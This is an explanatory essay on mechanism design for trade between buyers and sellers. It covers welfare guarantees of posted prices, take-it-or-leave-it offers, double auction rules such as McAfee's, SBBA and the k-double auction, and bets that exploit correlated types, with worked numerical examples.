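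When a buyer with value 1 meets a seller with cost 0, their trade adds 1 to the budget. Every other worthwhile trade reduces the budget. If a zero-cost seller sells to an ordinary buyer with value v, the gain is v and the budget falls by ε + v/k. The same holds when a buyer with value 1 buys from an ordinary seller with cost c, with 1 − c in place of v. A trade between two ordinary traders gains less than 1 and reduces the budget by more than 1.

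As ε shrinks, the mixed trades, in which only one trader is ordinary, all yield about k units of gains per unit of budget. Together they yield gains of 2kP² and would take 2P² out of the budget, but trades between the two extreme types add only P² to it. The second best can therefore include only half of the mixed gains and none of the trades between ordinary traders. Its gains are (1 + k)P², while the first-best gains are slightly more than (1 + 2k)P². The second best's share of the first-best gains is 64 percent for k = 1 and 51 percent for k = 9, and it tends to one half as k grows.

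Priors close to this limit are very unusual. With k = 9 and ε = 0.001, each trader has the extreme type about 0.2 percent of the time, and the second best still achieves about 83 percent of the gains. Liu and colleagues report a later result that raises the guarantee to about 72.5 percent for bounded priors if the buyer's hazard rate, the density at a value divided by the probability of a higher value, never falls as the value rises. The uniform distribution meets this condition.

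### Posted prices can lose almost all the gains

Posted prices are the only mechanisms that have dominant strategies and exact budget balance. Liad Blumrosen and Shahar Dobzinski first proved that they guarantee no fixed share of the gains from trade. A pair of priors that depends on a number n shows why. For 0 ≤ z < n, the buyer's value exceeds z with probability e^(−z), and the seller's cost is at most z with probability e^(−(n − z)). The buyer's value is never above n, so it equals n with probability e^(−n), and the seller's cost is 0 with the same probability.

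At a price p, the seller accepts with probability e^(−(n − p)) and the buyer with probability e^(−p), so both accept with probability e^(−n), whatever the price. When they do, the buyer's value is on average less than 1 above the price and the seller's cost is on average less than 1 below it, so no price yields expected gains of more than 2e^(−n). The first-best gains are again the integral of F(z)(1 − G(z)). That product is e^(−n) at every point from 0 to n, so the first-best gains are n·e^(−n). The best posted price therefore achieves at most 2/n of them, which is 20 percent for n = 10 and 2 percent for n = 100.

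The second-best mechanism does much better with the same priors. Except at the two extreme types, the buyer's virtual value is v − 1 and the seller's virtual cost is c + 1. When n is large, the best rule allows trade if v exceeds c by at least about 1, which achieves about 2/e, or 74 percent, of the gains. By the equivalence theorem, a dominant-strategy mechanism could match this if its budget had to balance only on average.

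In this example the first-best gains, n·e^(−n), are tiny compared with the value of what the seller already has, since his cost averages about n − 1. *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact worst case for every ratio between the seller's average cost and the first-best gains. The welfare figures in the table follow from the figures for gains.

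| First-best gains relative to the seller's average cost | Share of gains that the best price guarantees | Share of welfare that the best price guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 64% | 74% |
| 1 | 54% | 77% |
| 1/10 | 36% | 94% |
| 1/100 | 26% | 99% |

The guaranteed share of gains depends on the ratio in the first column, κ. It rises towards 100 percent as κ grows and shrinks like 2/ln(1/κ) as κ goes to zero. For the simple priors above, ln(1/κ) is close to n, so the share that the best price secures shrinks at the same rate. These priors are not quite the worst, since at κ = 1/100 (n ≈ 4.8) the best price secures 38 percent of their gains, compared with 26 percent in the worst case.

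### The exact welfare guarantee of posted prices

The first row of the table gives the worst case for welfare. Lin and colleagues prove that the best posted price always achieves at least 0.738024 of first-best welfare, and that some priors come arbitrarily close to this figure, though none reaches it. Tao Jiang, Minbo Gao and Shaowei Cai found the same constant independently in 2026. Previous bounds had placed it between 0.7292 and 0.73805.

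In the hardest priors, suitably scaled, the buyer's value usually lies between about 0.26 and 0.61, but with a tiny probability η it equals 1 + 0.355/η. The seller's cost is 0 about 49 percent of the time and otherwise lies in the buyer's usual range. At a price just above 0, the seller accepts only if the cost is 0. The buyer's value averages 0.73, counting the rare high values, so the expected gains are 0.49 × 0.73, or about 0.355. At a price of 1, the seller practically always accepts but the buyer accepts only when the value is the rare high one, so the expected gains are about η × 0.355/η, which is also 0.355. The seller's costs are distributed so that every price in between is equally good.

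The first-best gains for these priors are 0.556, so every price yields about 64 percent of them. Adding the seller's average cost of 0.212 gives welfare of 0.567 out of a possible 0.769, or 73.8 percent.

To prove that no case is worse, Lin and colleagues fix the buyer's prior and construct a random price that meets a target for gains from trade for every possible seller's cost. Some single price must do at least as well as the random price does on average. The hard part is finding the buyer's prior for which this construction performs worst.

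The limit of 0.738024 also applies when the price is drawn at random. A designer who knows only one of the two priors can guarantee this share of first-best welfare with a random price, but at most half with a fixed price. Adding a second unit also lowers the guarantee. Lin and colleagues give an example in which the seller owns two units, both traders have decreasing marginal values, and every common price yields less than 0.7291 of first-best welfare.

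### Priors that suit a posted price

McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that a price between the two medians secures at least half of the first-best gains whenever the buyer's median value is above the seller's median cost. The expected gains at a price p are

F(p)·∫ₚ (1 − G(z)) dz + (1 − G(p))·∫₀ᵖ F(z) dz,

where the first integral runs from p upwards. The first term is what the buyer gains and the second is what the seller gains. Both F(p), the probability that the seller accepts, and 1 − G(p), the probability that the buyer accepts, are at least 1/2 when the price lies between the medians. Replace each by 1/2, and what remains under the integrals is at least F(z)(1 − G(z)) at every z. The integral of that product is the first-best gains, so the price secures at least half of them.

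Actual gains are often well above the guarantee. Suppose value and cost both follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. A price at the median, about 0.69, achieves 69 percent of the first-best gains. The best posted price, 1, achieves 74 percent, and the second-best mechanism achieves about 85 percent. McAfee also notes that private information causes the largest proportional losses when the seller's cost tends to be high, and the total gains are then small. The exact figures for posted prices follow the same pattern. A designer who adds up gains over many markets should therefore worry more about moderate losses in markets with a lot to gain than about the worst ratios.

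When the two traders draw their types from the same distribution F, the medians coincide and McAfee's guarantee applies. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, showed that the best price in this case is the mean, μ, so the designer needs to know only that one number from the prior. Moving the price from μ to some other p lowers the expected gains by the integral of F(z) − F(p) from p to μ, which is never negative because F never falls.

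They also sharpened the guarantee for types between 0 and 1. In the uniform case, their formula guarantees at least 63 percent of the first-best gains, and a price of 1/2 achieves 75 percent. But no share above one half can be guaranteed for all identical priors. Suppose each trader's type is 0 with probability 5 percent, 1 with probability 5 percent, and otherwise very close to 1/2. The first-best gains are then about 0.0475, and the best price achieves about 0.025, or 53 percent. Most of the gains come from trades between an extreme type and a type near 1/2, and half of the traders near 1/2 refuse to trade at a price of 1/2. As the extreme types become rarer, the share falls toward one half.

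The welfare guarantee for identical priors is much higher, at (2 + √2)/4, or about 85.4 percent.

### Offers from one side

A designer who keeps the budget exactly balanced can do better than posted prices by requiring dominant strategies on only one side. Without lotteries, such mechanisms are the take-it-or-leave-it offers that Dobzinski and Shaulker characterised. If the seller has the dominant strategy, each report by the buyer corresponds to one price, so the buyer in effect picks the price she prefers from a list. If the buyer has the dominant strategy, the seller picks the price.

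If the distribution of the buyer's value is unrestricted, letting the seller name the price can lose most of the gains from trade. Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the buyer's value is at least x with probability 1/x, for x from 1 to 1,000. Every price in this range then earns the seller 1 on average, and a tiny change in the distribution makes 1,000 strictly his best price. At a price of 1 he would always sell, and the gains would average 1 + ln 1,000, or about 7.9. At a price of 1,000 they average 1, which is 13 percent of that. This share falls toward zero as the range of values grows, so the seller's offer guarantees no fixed share of the gains. It guarantees no fixed share of welfare either, because welfare equals the gains when the seller's cost is 0.

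In the mirror-image example, the buyer makes the offer. She has value 1, and the seller's cost is at most t with probability x/(1 − t), for t from 0 to 1 − x. Every offer in this range gives her an expected profit of x, and a slight change in the prior makes 0 her best offer. The expected gains from trade are then x, out of a possible x(1 + ln(1/x)). For x = 1/1,000 this is again 13 percent, but welfare is 99 percent of the first best, because the seller keeps a good that is worth almost as much to him as to the buyer. The ratio of welfare to the first best is 1 − x·ln(1/x), which is lowest at x = 1/e, at 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent. Dobzinski and Shaulker report that the buyer's offer always secures at least this share of first-best welfare, even if value and cost are correlated.

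In each of the two examples, an offer from the other side would have secured all the gains. The random-offerer mechanism tosses a coin to decide who makes the offer, and it guarantees a fixed share of the first-best gains. Researchers first proved a guarantee of about 12 percent in 2022 and have raised it several times since. According to Liu and colleagues, the best current lower bound is 1/e, or about 36.8 percent, from Xiaohui Bei, Wenhao Wu and Shengwei Zhou. Heyang Shang and Jing Chen constructed priors for which the mechanism secures only about 43.7 percent, so the exact guarantee lies between these two numbers, below the second best's guarantee of one half.

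The trader who receives the offer has a dominant strategy, but because of the coin toss, either trader may have to make it, so both need correct beliefs. If the buyer's hazard rate never falls, the seller's offer alone secures at least 1/(e − 1) of the first-best gains, or about 58 percent.

### A reserve price for the buyer's offer

A buyer's offer loses welfare when she bids too low, so Dobzinski and Shaulker add a reserve price, a minimum for her offer. Priceline's "Name Your Own Price" service similarly rejected bids for hotels and flights below an undisclosed reserve. The seller still has a dominant strategy, but the buyer must know the distribution of the seller's costs to choose her offer well. Only the designer needs to know the distribution of the buyer's value.

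A reserve shuts out every buyer whose value is below it. Take the seller's prior from the last example with x = 0.455. Without a reserve, a buyer with value 1 offers 0, and welfare is 64 percent of the first best. With a reserve of 0.15, she offers 0.15, the seller accepts about 54 percent of the time, and welfare rises to 72 percent. But a buyer with a value just below 0.15 can no longer trade, which leaves welfare in her case at 72 percent of the first best as well. A reserve of 0.3 would raise welfare to 80 percent for the buyer with value 1, but welfare for a buyer with a value just below 0.3 would be only 53 percent.

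This prior is close to the worst for a designer who knows only the seller's distribution. Dobzinski and Shaulker prove that she can always find a reserve that secures at least 71 percent of first-best welfare at every buyer value, and this example shows that she cannot guarantee more than 71.6 percent. If she also knows the buyer's prior, she can choose a reserve that does well at the buyer values that matter most. Dobzinski and Shaulker compare 19 candidate reserves, bound the welfare from each in every range of buyer values, and use a linear program to find the buyer's prior that is worst for all of them together. Even under that prior, one of the reserves secures at least 74.6 percent of first-best welfare.

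The best posted price can guarantee only 0.738, so some Bayesian mechanisms have a strictly better welfare guarantee than any dominant-strategy mechanism with exact balance. The proven advantage is less than one percentage point, but the true advantage may be larger, because a longer list of reserves should improve the bound and because the buyer's offer is only one kind of Bayesian mechanism. The second best's exact welfare guarantee is unknown. It is at least 0.746, and no Bayesian mechanism without lotteries can guarantee more than 0.89.

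In the uniform case, the reserve changes nothing in total. Let the reserve r be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. A buyer whose value is at least 2r offers v/2, as she would without a reserve. A buyer with a value between r and 2r offers r, and a buyer with a lower value offers nothing. An offer of o succeeds with probability o against a cost that averages o/2, so it yields gains of o(v − o/2). Averaged over buyer values, the two groups who trade contribute

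(1/8 − r³) + r³ = 1/8,

exactly what a posted price of 1/2 yields. A reserve above 1/2 is too high for any buyer to want to exceed it, so it works like a posted price of r and yields less than 1/8.

Raising the reserve from 0 to 1/2 only shifts expected gains from the buyer to the seller. Without a reserve, the buyer's expected gain is 1/12 and the seller's is 1/24. With a reserve of 1/2, each expects 1/16.

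## Double auctions with many traders

With one buyer and one seller, a price based on reports must depend on the reports of the two people who trade at it. The designer must therefore fix the price in advance to get dominant strategies and exact budget balance. A larger market also has traders who nearly trade but don't, and a mechanism can set the price from their reports because they neither pay nor receive it.

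Suppose four buyers each want one unit of a good and value it at 9, 8, 6 and 4, and four sellers each own one unit and have costs of 1, 3, 5 and 9. Let b₁, b₂, … be the buyers' reports from highest to lowest, and c₁, c₂, … the sellers' reports from lowest to highest. Let n be the last rank at which the buyer's report is at least as high as the seller's. Here n is 3, and the three worthwhile trades yield gains of 8, 5 and 1, or 14 in total.

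### Four rules for one order book

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, the first n pairs trade. Each buyer in these pairs pays the higher of cₙ and bₙ₊₁, and each seller receives the lower of bₙ and cₙ₊₁. In the example, the buyers pay 5 and the sellers receive 6, so the broker loses 1 on each of three trades. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy because each trader's price is the threshold their report must meet for them to trade. The buyer with value 9 would still buy with any report above 5, and the seller with cost 1 would still sell with any ask below 6.

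McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, found a rule that never runs a deficit. Its candidate price is halfway between bₙ₊₁ and cₙ₊₁, the best reports among the traders left out. If the candidate lies between cₙ and bₙ, all n pairs trade at it. Otherwise the nth pair drops out, the other buyers pay bₙ and the other sellers receive cₙ. In the example the candidate is 6.5, which is more than the third buyer would pay, so two pairs trade, with the buyers paying 6 and the sellers receiving 5. The gains are 13, of which the broker keeps 2. If the fourth seller's cost were 7, the candidate would be 5.5, all three pairs would trade, and the broker would keep nothing.

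Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy here too, because the price always comes from the reports of people who do not trade. The buyer with value 6 could get back into the trade by reporting 7, but the candidate price of 6.5 would then pass the test, and she would pay that price for a good worth 6 to her.

McAfee's rule loses at most the least valuable trade, so it achieves at least a share 1 − 1/n of the first-best gains. But the broker may keep nearly all of the gains. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016) describe this kind of market in *SBBA*. Nine buyers value the good at 10 and a tenth buyer values it at 9.9, while nine sellers have a cost of 0 and a tenth seller has a cost of 0.1. The tenth pair drops out, the other buyers pay 9.9 and the other sellers receive 0.1. The broker keeps 88.2 of the 90 in gains from the nine trades.

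Their own mechanism, the strongly budget-balanced double auction (SBBA), uses a single price, the lower of bₙ and cₙ₊₁. If that is cₙ₊₁, all n pairs trade. Otherwise the price is bₙ, the nth buyer drops out, and a lottery excludes one of the n sellers. In the example the price is 6. The buyers with values 9 and 8 buy, and each of the three cheapest sellers sells with probability 2/3. The buyers' values total 17 and the sellers' expected costs total 6, so the expected gains are 11, all of which go to the traders.

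A seller with a cost below 6 cannot change the price or his chance of selling with any ask below 6, and a higher ask would exclude him from trading. This requires the lottery, because if the two sellers with the lowest asks always sold, the seller with cost 5 would ask for less than 3 to win a sale at 6. Each buyer who trades again pays the lowest report with which he would still have traded.

Segal-Halevi and colleagues describe the expected gains of SBBA as the same as McAfee's. The two rules have the same guarantee, 1 − 1/n, but their gains can differ. Here they are 11 under SBBA and 13 under McAfee's rule, because SBBA's lottery may exclude the seller with cost 1. The traders happen to get 11 under both rules in this example. If the two lowest costs were both 1, they would get 13 under McAfee's rule and 12.33 under SBBA. If both were 3, they would get 9 under McAfee's rule and 9.67 under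 SBBA.

The k-double auction ranks all the reports together. With m traders on each side, the price lies a fraction k of the way from the mth lowest report to the next one up. In the example these are 5 and 6, so k = 1/2 gives a price of 5.5. Honest reports would produce all three trades and exact budget balance. But the buyer with value 6 would pay only about 5 if she bid just above 5, and the seller with cost 5 likewise has reason to ask for more. If both shade their reports too far, they miss a trade worth 1. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, trace the auction's inefficiency to this shading.

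| Rule | Trades | Buyers pay | Sellers receive | Gains | Broker's balance | Traders' gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | −3 | 17 |
| McAfee's rule | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 | 2 | 11 |
| SBBA (expected) | 2 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| k-double auction with k = 1/2, if traders were honest | 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

When k = 1, the price is the upper of the two middle reports. A seller trades only if his ask is below the price, so his ask never sets the price at which he trades, and honest reporting is a dominant strategy for him. Buyers still shade their bids. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, analysed this version because only one side's behaviour has to be worked out.

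### How much buyers shade

A buyer who raises her bid a little gains if she overtakes the report that stood between her and a purchase. She loses if her own bid was already setting the price, because she then pays more for a good she would have bought anyway. Satterthwaite and Williams calculate the balance for a buyer who expects everyone else to be honest, when both sides draw their types from the same distribution F with density f. Her best bid b satisfies

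v − b = F(b) / (m·f(b)).

In the uniform case this gives b = v·m/(m + 1). Bidding by the same formula is an exact equilibrium when the other buyers shade too. A lone buyer bids half her value, as in the take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a buyer in a market with nine traders on each side bids 90 percent of hers.

For other priors, Satterthwaite and Williams prove that in every equilibrium where sellers are honest and buyers share a strategy, a buyer shades their bid by at most a constant divided by m. The constant depends on the buyer's value and the priors.

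Having more traders also removes some of the bad equilibria of the two-person auction. With one buyer and one seller, both can settle on 1/2 as the only serious offer. With two or more traders on each side, buyers who bid the same amount might face a lottery for too few goods, and any of them could bid slightly more and be sure to get one. Bids must therefore rise with values wherever trade is possible. One very bad equilibrium remains, in which every buyer bids 0, every seller asks for 1 and nobody trades.

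### How fast the losses shrink

When traders shade by an amount of order 1/m, the auction misses only trades with gains of order 1/m. The number of traders whose types lie that close to the price stays roughly constant as the market grows, so the total loss is also of order 1/m. The share of potential gains lost is of order 1/m², because potential gains grow in proportion to m. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* proves this rate for the k-double auction and compares it with 1/m for a dual-price mechanism, such as McAfee's, and 1/√m for a fixed price.

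The fixed price does badly because supply and demand rarely match exactly. With 100 traders on each side and a price of 1/2, about 50 buyers and 50 sellers want to trade, but each number typically varies by about five. Some traders on the longer side therefore can't trade. They have to be chosen by lottery, since favouring those who claimed to be keenest would reward exaggeration, so a buyer with a value of 0.95 is as likely to miss out as one with a value of 0.55. The expected loss is about 5.2 percent of the gains from trade.

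Tatur nevertheless ranks McAfee's rule equal to the k-double auction. The two rankings differ in whether they count the broker's income as a loss. In a large uniform market, McAfee's rule drops a trade about half the time, for an expected loss of about 1/(2m). Potential gains are about m/4, so the share lost is about 2/m². But whenever the rule drops a trade, the broker also collects the difference between the two prices on each of the remaining trades, about m/2 of them. The broker's expected income approaches 1/4 as the market grows. Counting it as a loss adds about 1/m to the share lost, which soon exceeds the share lost from dropped trades.

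Tatur returns the broker's expected income to the traders in equal shares. Each share is fixed in advance, so it gives no trader a reason to lie. But the designer must know the prior to calculate the shares, and the budget then balances only on average. A designer who can't do this must decide whether to count the broker's income as a loss, as with one buyer and one seller.

In the uniform case, the gap between the rules is already visible in small markets. The table gives the percentage of first-best gains that each rule loses. The figures come from Satterthwaite and Williams and from Yoon's *The Modified Vickrey Double Auction* (2001), and those for McAfee's rule count the broker's income as a gain.

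| Traders on each side | Second best | Double auction with k = 1 | VCG with an entry fee | McAfee's rule | Fixed price of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 11.9 | 17.7 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 13.5 |

Yoon also quotes figures for k = 1/2, where the equilibria differ little. With two traders on each side, the best equilibrium loses 5.6 percent and the worst 6.3 percent. With eight on each side, both lose 0.39 percent.

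These figures assume uniform types, and a designer may worry about other priors. In *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, Satterthwaite and Williams adapt a computer science method for ranking algorithms. For each market size, they find the largest share of gains that a mechanism loses over a range of priors, and they compare how quickly this worst-case share falls as the market grows. No Bayesian truthful mechanism with interim participation and budget balance on average has a worst-case share that falls at a faster rate than the k-double auction's.

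Another mechanism could still do better in a small market or under a particular prior. Their calculations for two, four and eight traders on each side, with various priors, find that the k-double auction loses at most slightly more than the second-best mechanism, which has to be redesigned for each prior while the k-double auction keeps the same rules. Traders still need the prior to choose their bids, but in a large market they would lose very little by ignoring it and bidding honestly.

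### The smallest subsidy and the smallest loss

A designer can also start from VCG payments and look for money to cover the deficit. In the uniform case, the buyers' price and the sellers' price are the two middle reports out of 2m, which are 1/(2m + 1) apart on average. There are m/2 trades on average, so the expected deficit is m/(4m + 2). This is 1/6 for one pair and approaches 1/4 as the market grows, because the number of trades grows at the same rate as the gap between the prices shrinks.

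Tatur gives the limit for general priors. Suppose there are A·m sellers and B·m buyers, and let p* be the price at which expected supply equals expected demand. If f and g are the densities of costs and values at p*, the deficit approaches

A·F(p*) / (A·f + B·g).

No efficient mechanism with voluntary participation can have a smaller deficit in the limit. A model with infinitely many traders would not show this, because everyone in it could trade at p* with no deficit.

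To remove the deficit, Tatur charges a fixed fee R on each trade. The mechanism subtracts R from every buyer's report, applies the VCG rule to the result, and adds R to what each successful buyer pays. Truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy because a buyer who must pay R on top of the price has the same incentives as one whose value is lower by R. The outcome is the same whichever side formally pays the fee.

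In a large uniform market, the fee has to raise 1/4 from about m/2 trades, so R is about 1/(2m). It reduces the number of trades by about m·R/2. The gains from the missing trades range from 0 to R and average half of it, which makes the loss m·R²/4, or 1/(16m). For general priors the loss is approximately

A·B·f·g / (2m·(A·f + B·g)³).

Tatur proves that no Bayesian truthful mechanism with interim participation and no expected deficit can do better than this as m grows, so the fee reaches the second best in the limit. In the uniform case, the fee reaches it at any market size, because the second-best rule also handicaps every buyer by the same amount.

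The formula also works for small markets. In Tatur's example, two sellers have costs between $0 and $100 and four buyers have values between $0 and $120, with bell-shaped distributions. The formula predicts a minimum loss of $1.50, and a numerical calculation gives about $1.30, or 2 percent of the potential gains.

In the original order book, a fee of 0.5 lets all three trades take place, with buyers paying 5.5 and sellers receiving 5.5, so the budget happens to balance. With a fee of 0.2, the broker loses 1.8. A fee of 1.2 eliminates the third trade, and buyers pay 6 and sellers receive 5, exactly as under McAfee's rule. The designer must choose the fee before seeing the reports, so she needs the prior, which McAfee's rule does not require. In a large uniform market, half the correct fee leaves an expected deficit of 1/8. Twice the correct fee gives the broker a surplus of 1/4 and quadruples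 the welfare loss to 1/(4m), which is still half the loss under McAfee's rule.

A government could cover the deficit from taxes, but Tatur points out that the benefit of making every worthwhile trade shrinks as the market grows, while the deficit does not. With ten traders on each side and uniformly distributed values, full efficiency would add 0.006 to the gains from trade and require a subsidy of 0.238. The subsidy is worthwhile only if raising a dollar in taxes wastes less than about 2.5 cents.

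Babaioff and Nisan (2004), in *Concurrent Auctions Across The Supply Chain*, balance the budget on average with a lottery between VCG and a rule that always drops the nth pair, as in the second branch of McAfee's rule. In the order book, dropping the pair with probability 3/5 would balance the surplus of 2 from dropping it against the deficit of 3 under VCG, and yield expected gains of 13.4. Here too the designer must set the probability from the prior. The mechanism is universally truthful, since honesty is dominant under both rules. In simulations with 25 uniform buyers and 25 uniform sellers, all of these rules secured more than 99 percent of the available value. With 50 buyers and 5 sellers, McAfee's rule fell about 5 percent behind the lottery, because a single dropped trade matters more when there are at most five.

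Yoon's version of VCG charges traders an entry fee whether or not they trade. The fee keeps out buyers with low values and sellers with high costs, and in a large market this loses more welfare than McAfee's rule (0.029 percent against 0.019 percent with 100 traders on each side). But when every trader on one side expects to gain enough from taking part, an entry fee can cover VCG's deficit without preventing any worthwhile trade. In Yoon's example, five sellers have costs uniform on [0, 1] and two buyers have values of at least 0.5. Even a buyer with a value of 0.5 expects to gain 0.1875 under VCG. The price sellers receive exceeds the price buyers pay by at most 1/6 on average, so charging each buyer 1/6 covers the expected deficit, and both buyers still join. Traders need beliefs about the others to decide whether to enter, but not to choose their reports once they are in.

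### Exact balance with more than two traders

None of the dominant-strategy rules with fees balances the budget in every case. Hagerty and Rogerson conjectured that posted prices might be the only mechanisms that combine dominant strategies, exact balance and ex post participation in larger markets, as they are for two traders. *Robust double auction mechanisms* (Yoon, 2021) gives a counterexample with one seller and two buyers. The lower of the two bids sets the price, and the higher bidder buys if the seller's cost is below it. If the bids are 0.7 and 0.5 and the seller's cost is 0.3, the good sells for 0.5. The losing buyer sets the price but cannot gain by changing her bid, since she would have to bid above 0.7 to win and would then pay 0.7.

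Yoon then shows that this cannot happen if the mechanism is also non-bossy, meaning that nobody can change what others pay or receive without changing their own trade or payment. The mechanism in the example violates this condition, because if the losing buyer bids 0.4 instead of 0.5, the other buyer pays less while the losing buyer's own outcome stays the same.

The proof assumes a rule without lotteries, one price for all buyers and one for all sellers, and zero payoff for a buyer with value 0 or a seller with cost 1. Traders' own reports cannot affect their price, and everybody who trades faces the same price, so nobody who trades can affect it. Non-bossiness means that those who don't trade cannot affect it either, so the price must be constant.

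The constant may depend on who trades. A mechanism could offer the good to one buyer at 0.6 and, if that sale fails, to another at 0.4. If the two prices were reversed, a seller with a cost of 0.3 could gain by claiming 0.5, which would block the sale at 0.4 and let her sell at 0.6.

Yoon also tried dropping non-bossiness and setting the price as a weighted sum of the reports ranked below the first n pairs. With at least two traders on each side, such rules always give somebody a reason to lie. Suppose the highest buyer's report below the first n pairs sets the price, and change the order book so that the buyers' values are 9, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and the sellers' costs are 1, 3, 5, 5.5 and 9. If everyone is honest, the price is 4 and the fourth buyer gains nothing. If she claims 10, the reports imply four worthwhile trades, and the price falls to 2, the fifth buyer's report. Only the seller with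 cost 1 still wants to sell. If the rationing order puts the fourth buyer first, she pays 2 for a good she values at 4.

Yoon concludes that it is quite difficult to find a reasonable mechanism other than posted prices, but SBBA is one. It is outside the family that Yoon rules out because its price may be bₙ, the report of a buyer in the first n pairs, who then does not trade. The main theorem does not apply to it because it uses a lottery and is bossy. Only the bossiness is essential, since the designer could replace the lottery with an order of sellers drawn up in advance and exclude whichever of the n sellers comes last in it. Honesty would still be dominant and the budget would still balance. But the gains in the original order book could then be as low as 9, if the seller with cost 1 came last. The lottery keeps the average gains above this minimum by making each of the n sellers equally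 likely to be excluded.

Bossiness makes a mechanism vulnerable to collusion. In that book the buyer with value 6 could report 5.1 and lower the price for the other two buyers by 0.9 each, at no cost to herself, so they might pay her to do it. McAfee's rule has the same weakness, but a posted price does not.

SBBA also loses more of the total gains than McAfee's rule, because the seller it excludes may have a very low cost. In a large uniform market, it excludes a buyer and a seller about half the time, and the lost gains average 1/4 when it does. The expected loss is therefore 1/8, or about 1/(2m) of the total gains. The traders still do better than under McAfee's rule with no money returned, where they lose about 1/m. With 100 traders on each side, they lose roughly 0.5 percent under SBBA, 1 percent under McAfee's rule and 5 percent under a fixed price.

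### Traders with several units

McAfee's rule can also be run with two clocks, one with a rising price for buyers and one with a falling price for sellers. In the original order book, suppose the buyers' clock starts at 0 and the sellers' clock at 10. The seller with cost 9 leaves first, and the buyers' clock then runs alone until the buyer with value 4 leaves. The clocks now show 4 and 9, and they run towards the midpoint, 6.5. The buyer with value 6 leaves before the clocks meet. The sellers' clock then runs alone until the seller with cost 5 leaves. The remaining pairs trade, with buyers paying 6 and sellers receiving 5, as before. Those who trade reveal only that they were still willing to trade when the clocks stopped, not their exact values or costs.

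The rule can reward misreporting when one trader wants several units. Suppose the values 9 and 6 belong to the same buyer, for her first and second units. If she reports both honestly, she buys one unit for 6, her own second value. If she reports only the 9, the candidate price becomes 4.5, halfway between a bid of 4 and an ask of 5, and she buys one unit at that price.

Loertscher and Mezzetti (2021), in *A dominant strategy double clock auction with estimation-based tâtonnement*, avoid this by setting the price only from the bids of traders who have left altogether. Traders state how many units they want to trade at the current clock price, and they may only reduce that number. Each time a trader's quantity falls to zero, the auctioneer estimates total supply and demand from the bids of everyone who has left. If estimated demand is higher, only the buyers' clock moves, and if estimated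 supply is higher, only the sellers' clock does. When the two are equal, both clocks move towards the price at which the estimates would balance. The price at which the clocks meet becomes the reserve price.

Estimated and actual quantities usually differ at the reserve price, so one side wants to trade more units than the other. The side that wants to trade fewer units trades all of them at the reserve price. The other side then competes for that quantity in a clock auction designed by Lawrence Ausubel, in which a trader secures a unit as soon as the rivals' remaining demand (or supply) is too small to take it.

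Suppose the estimates put the reserve at 4.5 in the example. The two remaining buyers want three units, and the sellers with costs 1 and 3 offer two. The buyer who wants two units wins one immediately at 4.5, because her rival wants only one. The rival wins the other at 6, when the first buyer stops bidding for a second unit. The first buyer's value for a second unit now affects only what her rival pays. The sellers receive 4.5 each, and the broker keeps 1.5.

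Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in this auction. Traders who leave cannot profit from having influenced the reserve, since staying in would only have led them to trade at a loss. Traders still active when the clocks meet have not influenced it. In the final phase, the price of each unit depends on rivals' bids. The auctioneer must show traders only the clock prices and the phase of the auction. If they could see each other's bids, honesty would still be a best reply to honest rivals, but it would no longer be dominant.

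Buyers pay at least the reserve and sellers receive at most the reserve, so there is never a deficit. The units that trade always go from the lowest costs to the highest values, but too few may trade if the estimate is off. The share of gains lost shrinks at least as fast as 1/m if the bids of those who leave reveal enough about everyone else's. Counting departures is not enough. Suppose each buyer wants up to two units and draws the two values independently. A buyer leaves only when both values are below the clock price, so when half the buyers have left, about 71 percent of all unit values are below it. An auctioneer who took the figure to be 50 percent would overestimate demand and set the reserve too high.

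## Correlated values and values that depend on others' information

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that a trader's type reveals nothing about the other trader's, but in practice it often does. An owner who values a house highly because the neighbourhood is improving should expect buyers to have noticed too. When types are correlated, the equivalence between Bayesian and dominant-strategy mechanisms can fail, and a designer may achieve every worthwhile trade without a subsidy by making each trader bet on what the other will report.

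### Betting on the other trader's type

In Myerson's example, the good is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer are again the eager types. Suppose now that both traders are eager in 30 percent of cases, both are reluctant in 30 percent, and each mixed pair occurs in 20 percent. An eager trader then has a 60 percent chance of meeting an eager one, compared with 40 percent for a reluctant trader. First-best gains average $38.

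With dominant strategies and ex post participation, making every worthwhile trade still requires a subsidy. Both types of buyer trade with an eager seller, so both must pay the same price, which can be at most $20. Only the eager buyer trades with a reluctant seller, and she can pay her full $100. By the same reasoning, the seller receives $80 from an eager buyer and nothing from a reluctant one. The broker therefore loses $60 when two eager traders meet and earns $20 when only one trader is eager, for an average deficit of $10. An eager buyer's information rent is $80 when the seller is eager, or $48 on average, and a reluctant buyer has no rent.

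The designer now adds a bet in which every buyer pays $144 if the seller reports $0 and receives $96 if he reports $80. A reluctant buyer breaks even on this bet, because 40 percent of $144 equals 60 percent of $96. An eager buyer loses $48 on average, which is her whole rent. The seller makes the mirror-image bet on the buyer's report. The two bets turn the broker's deficit of $10 into a surplus of $38, which the broker can return as a fixed payment of $19 to each trader.

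| Buyer's gain or loss | Seller is eager | Seller is reluctant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager buyer before the bet | 80 | 0 | 48 |
| Reluctant buyer before the bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet | −144 | 96 | −48 if eager, 0 if reluctant |
| Fixed payment | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Eager buyer in total | −45 | 115 | 19 |
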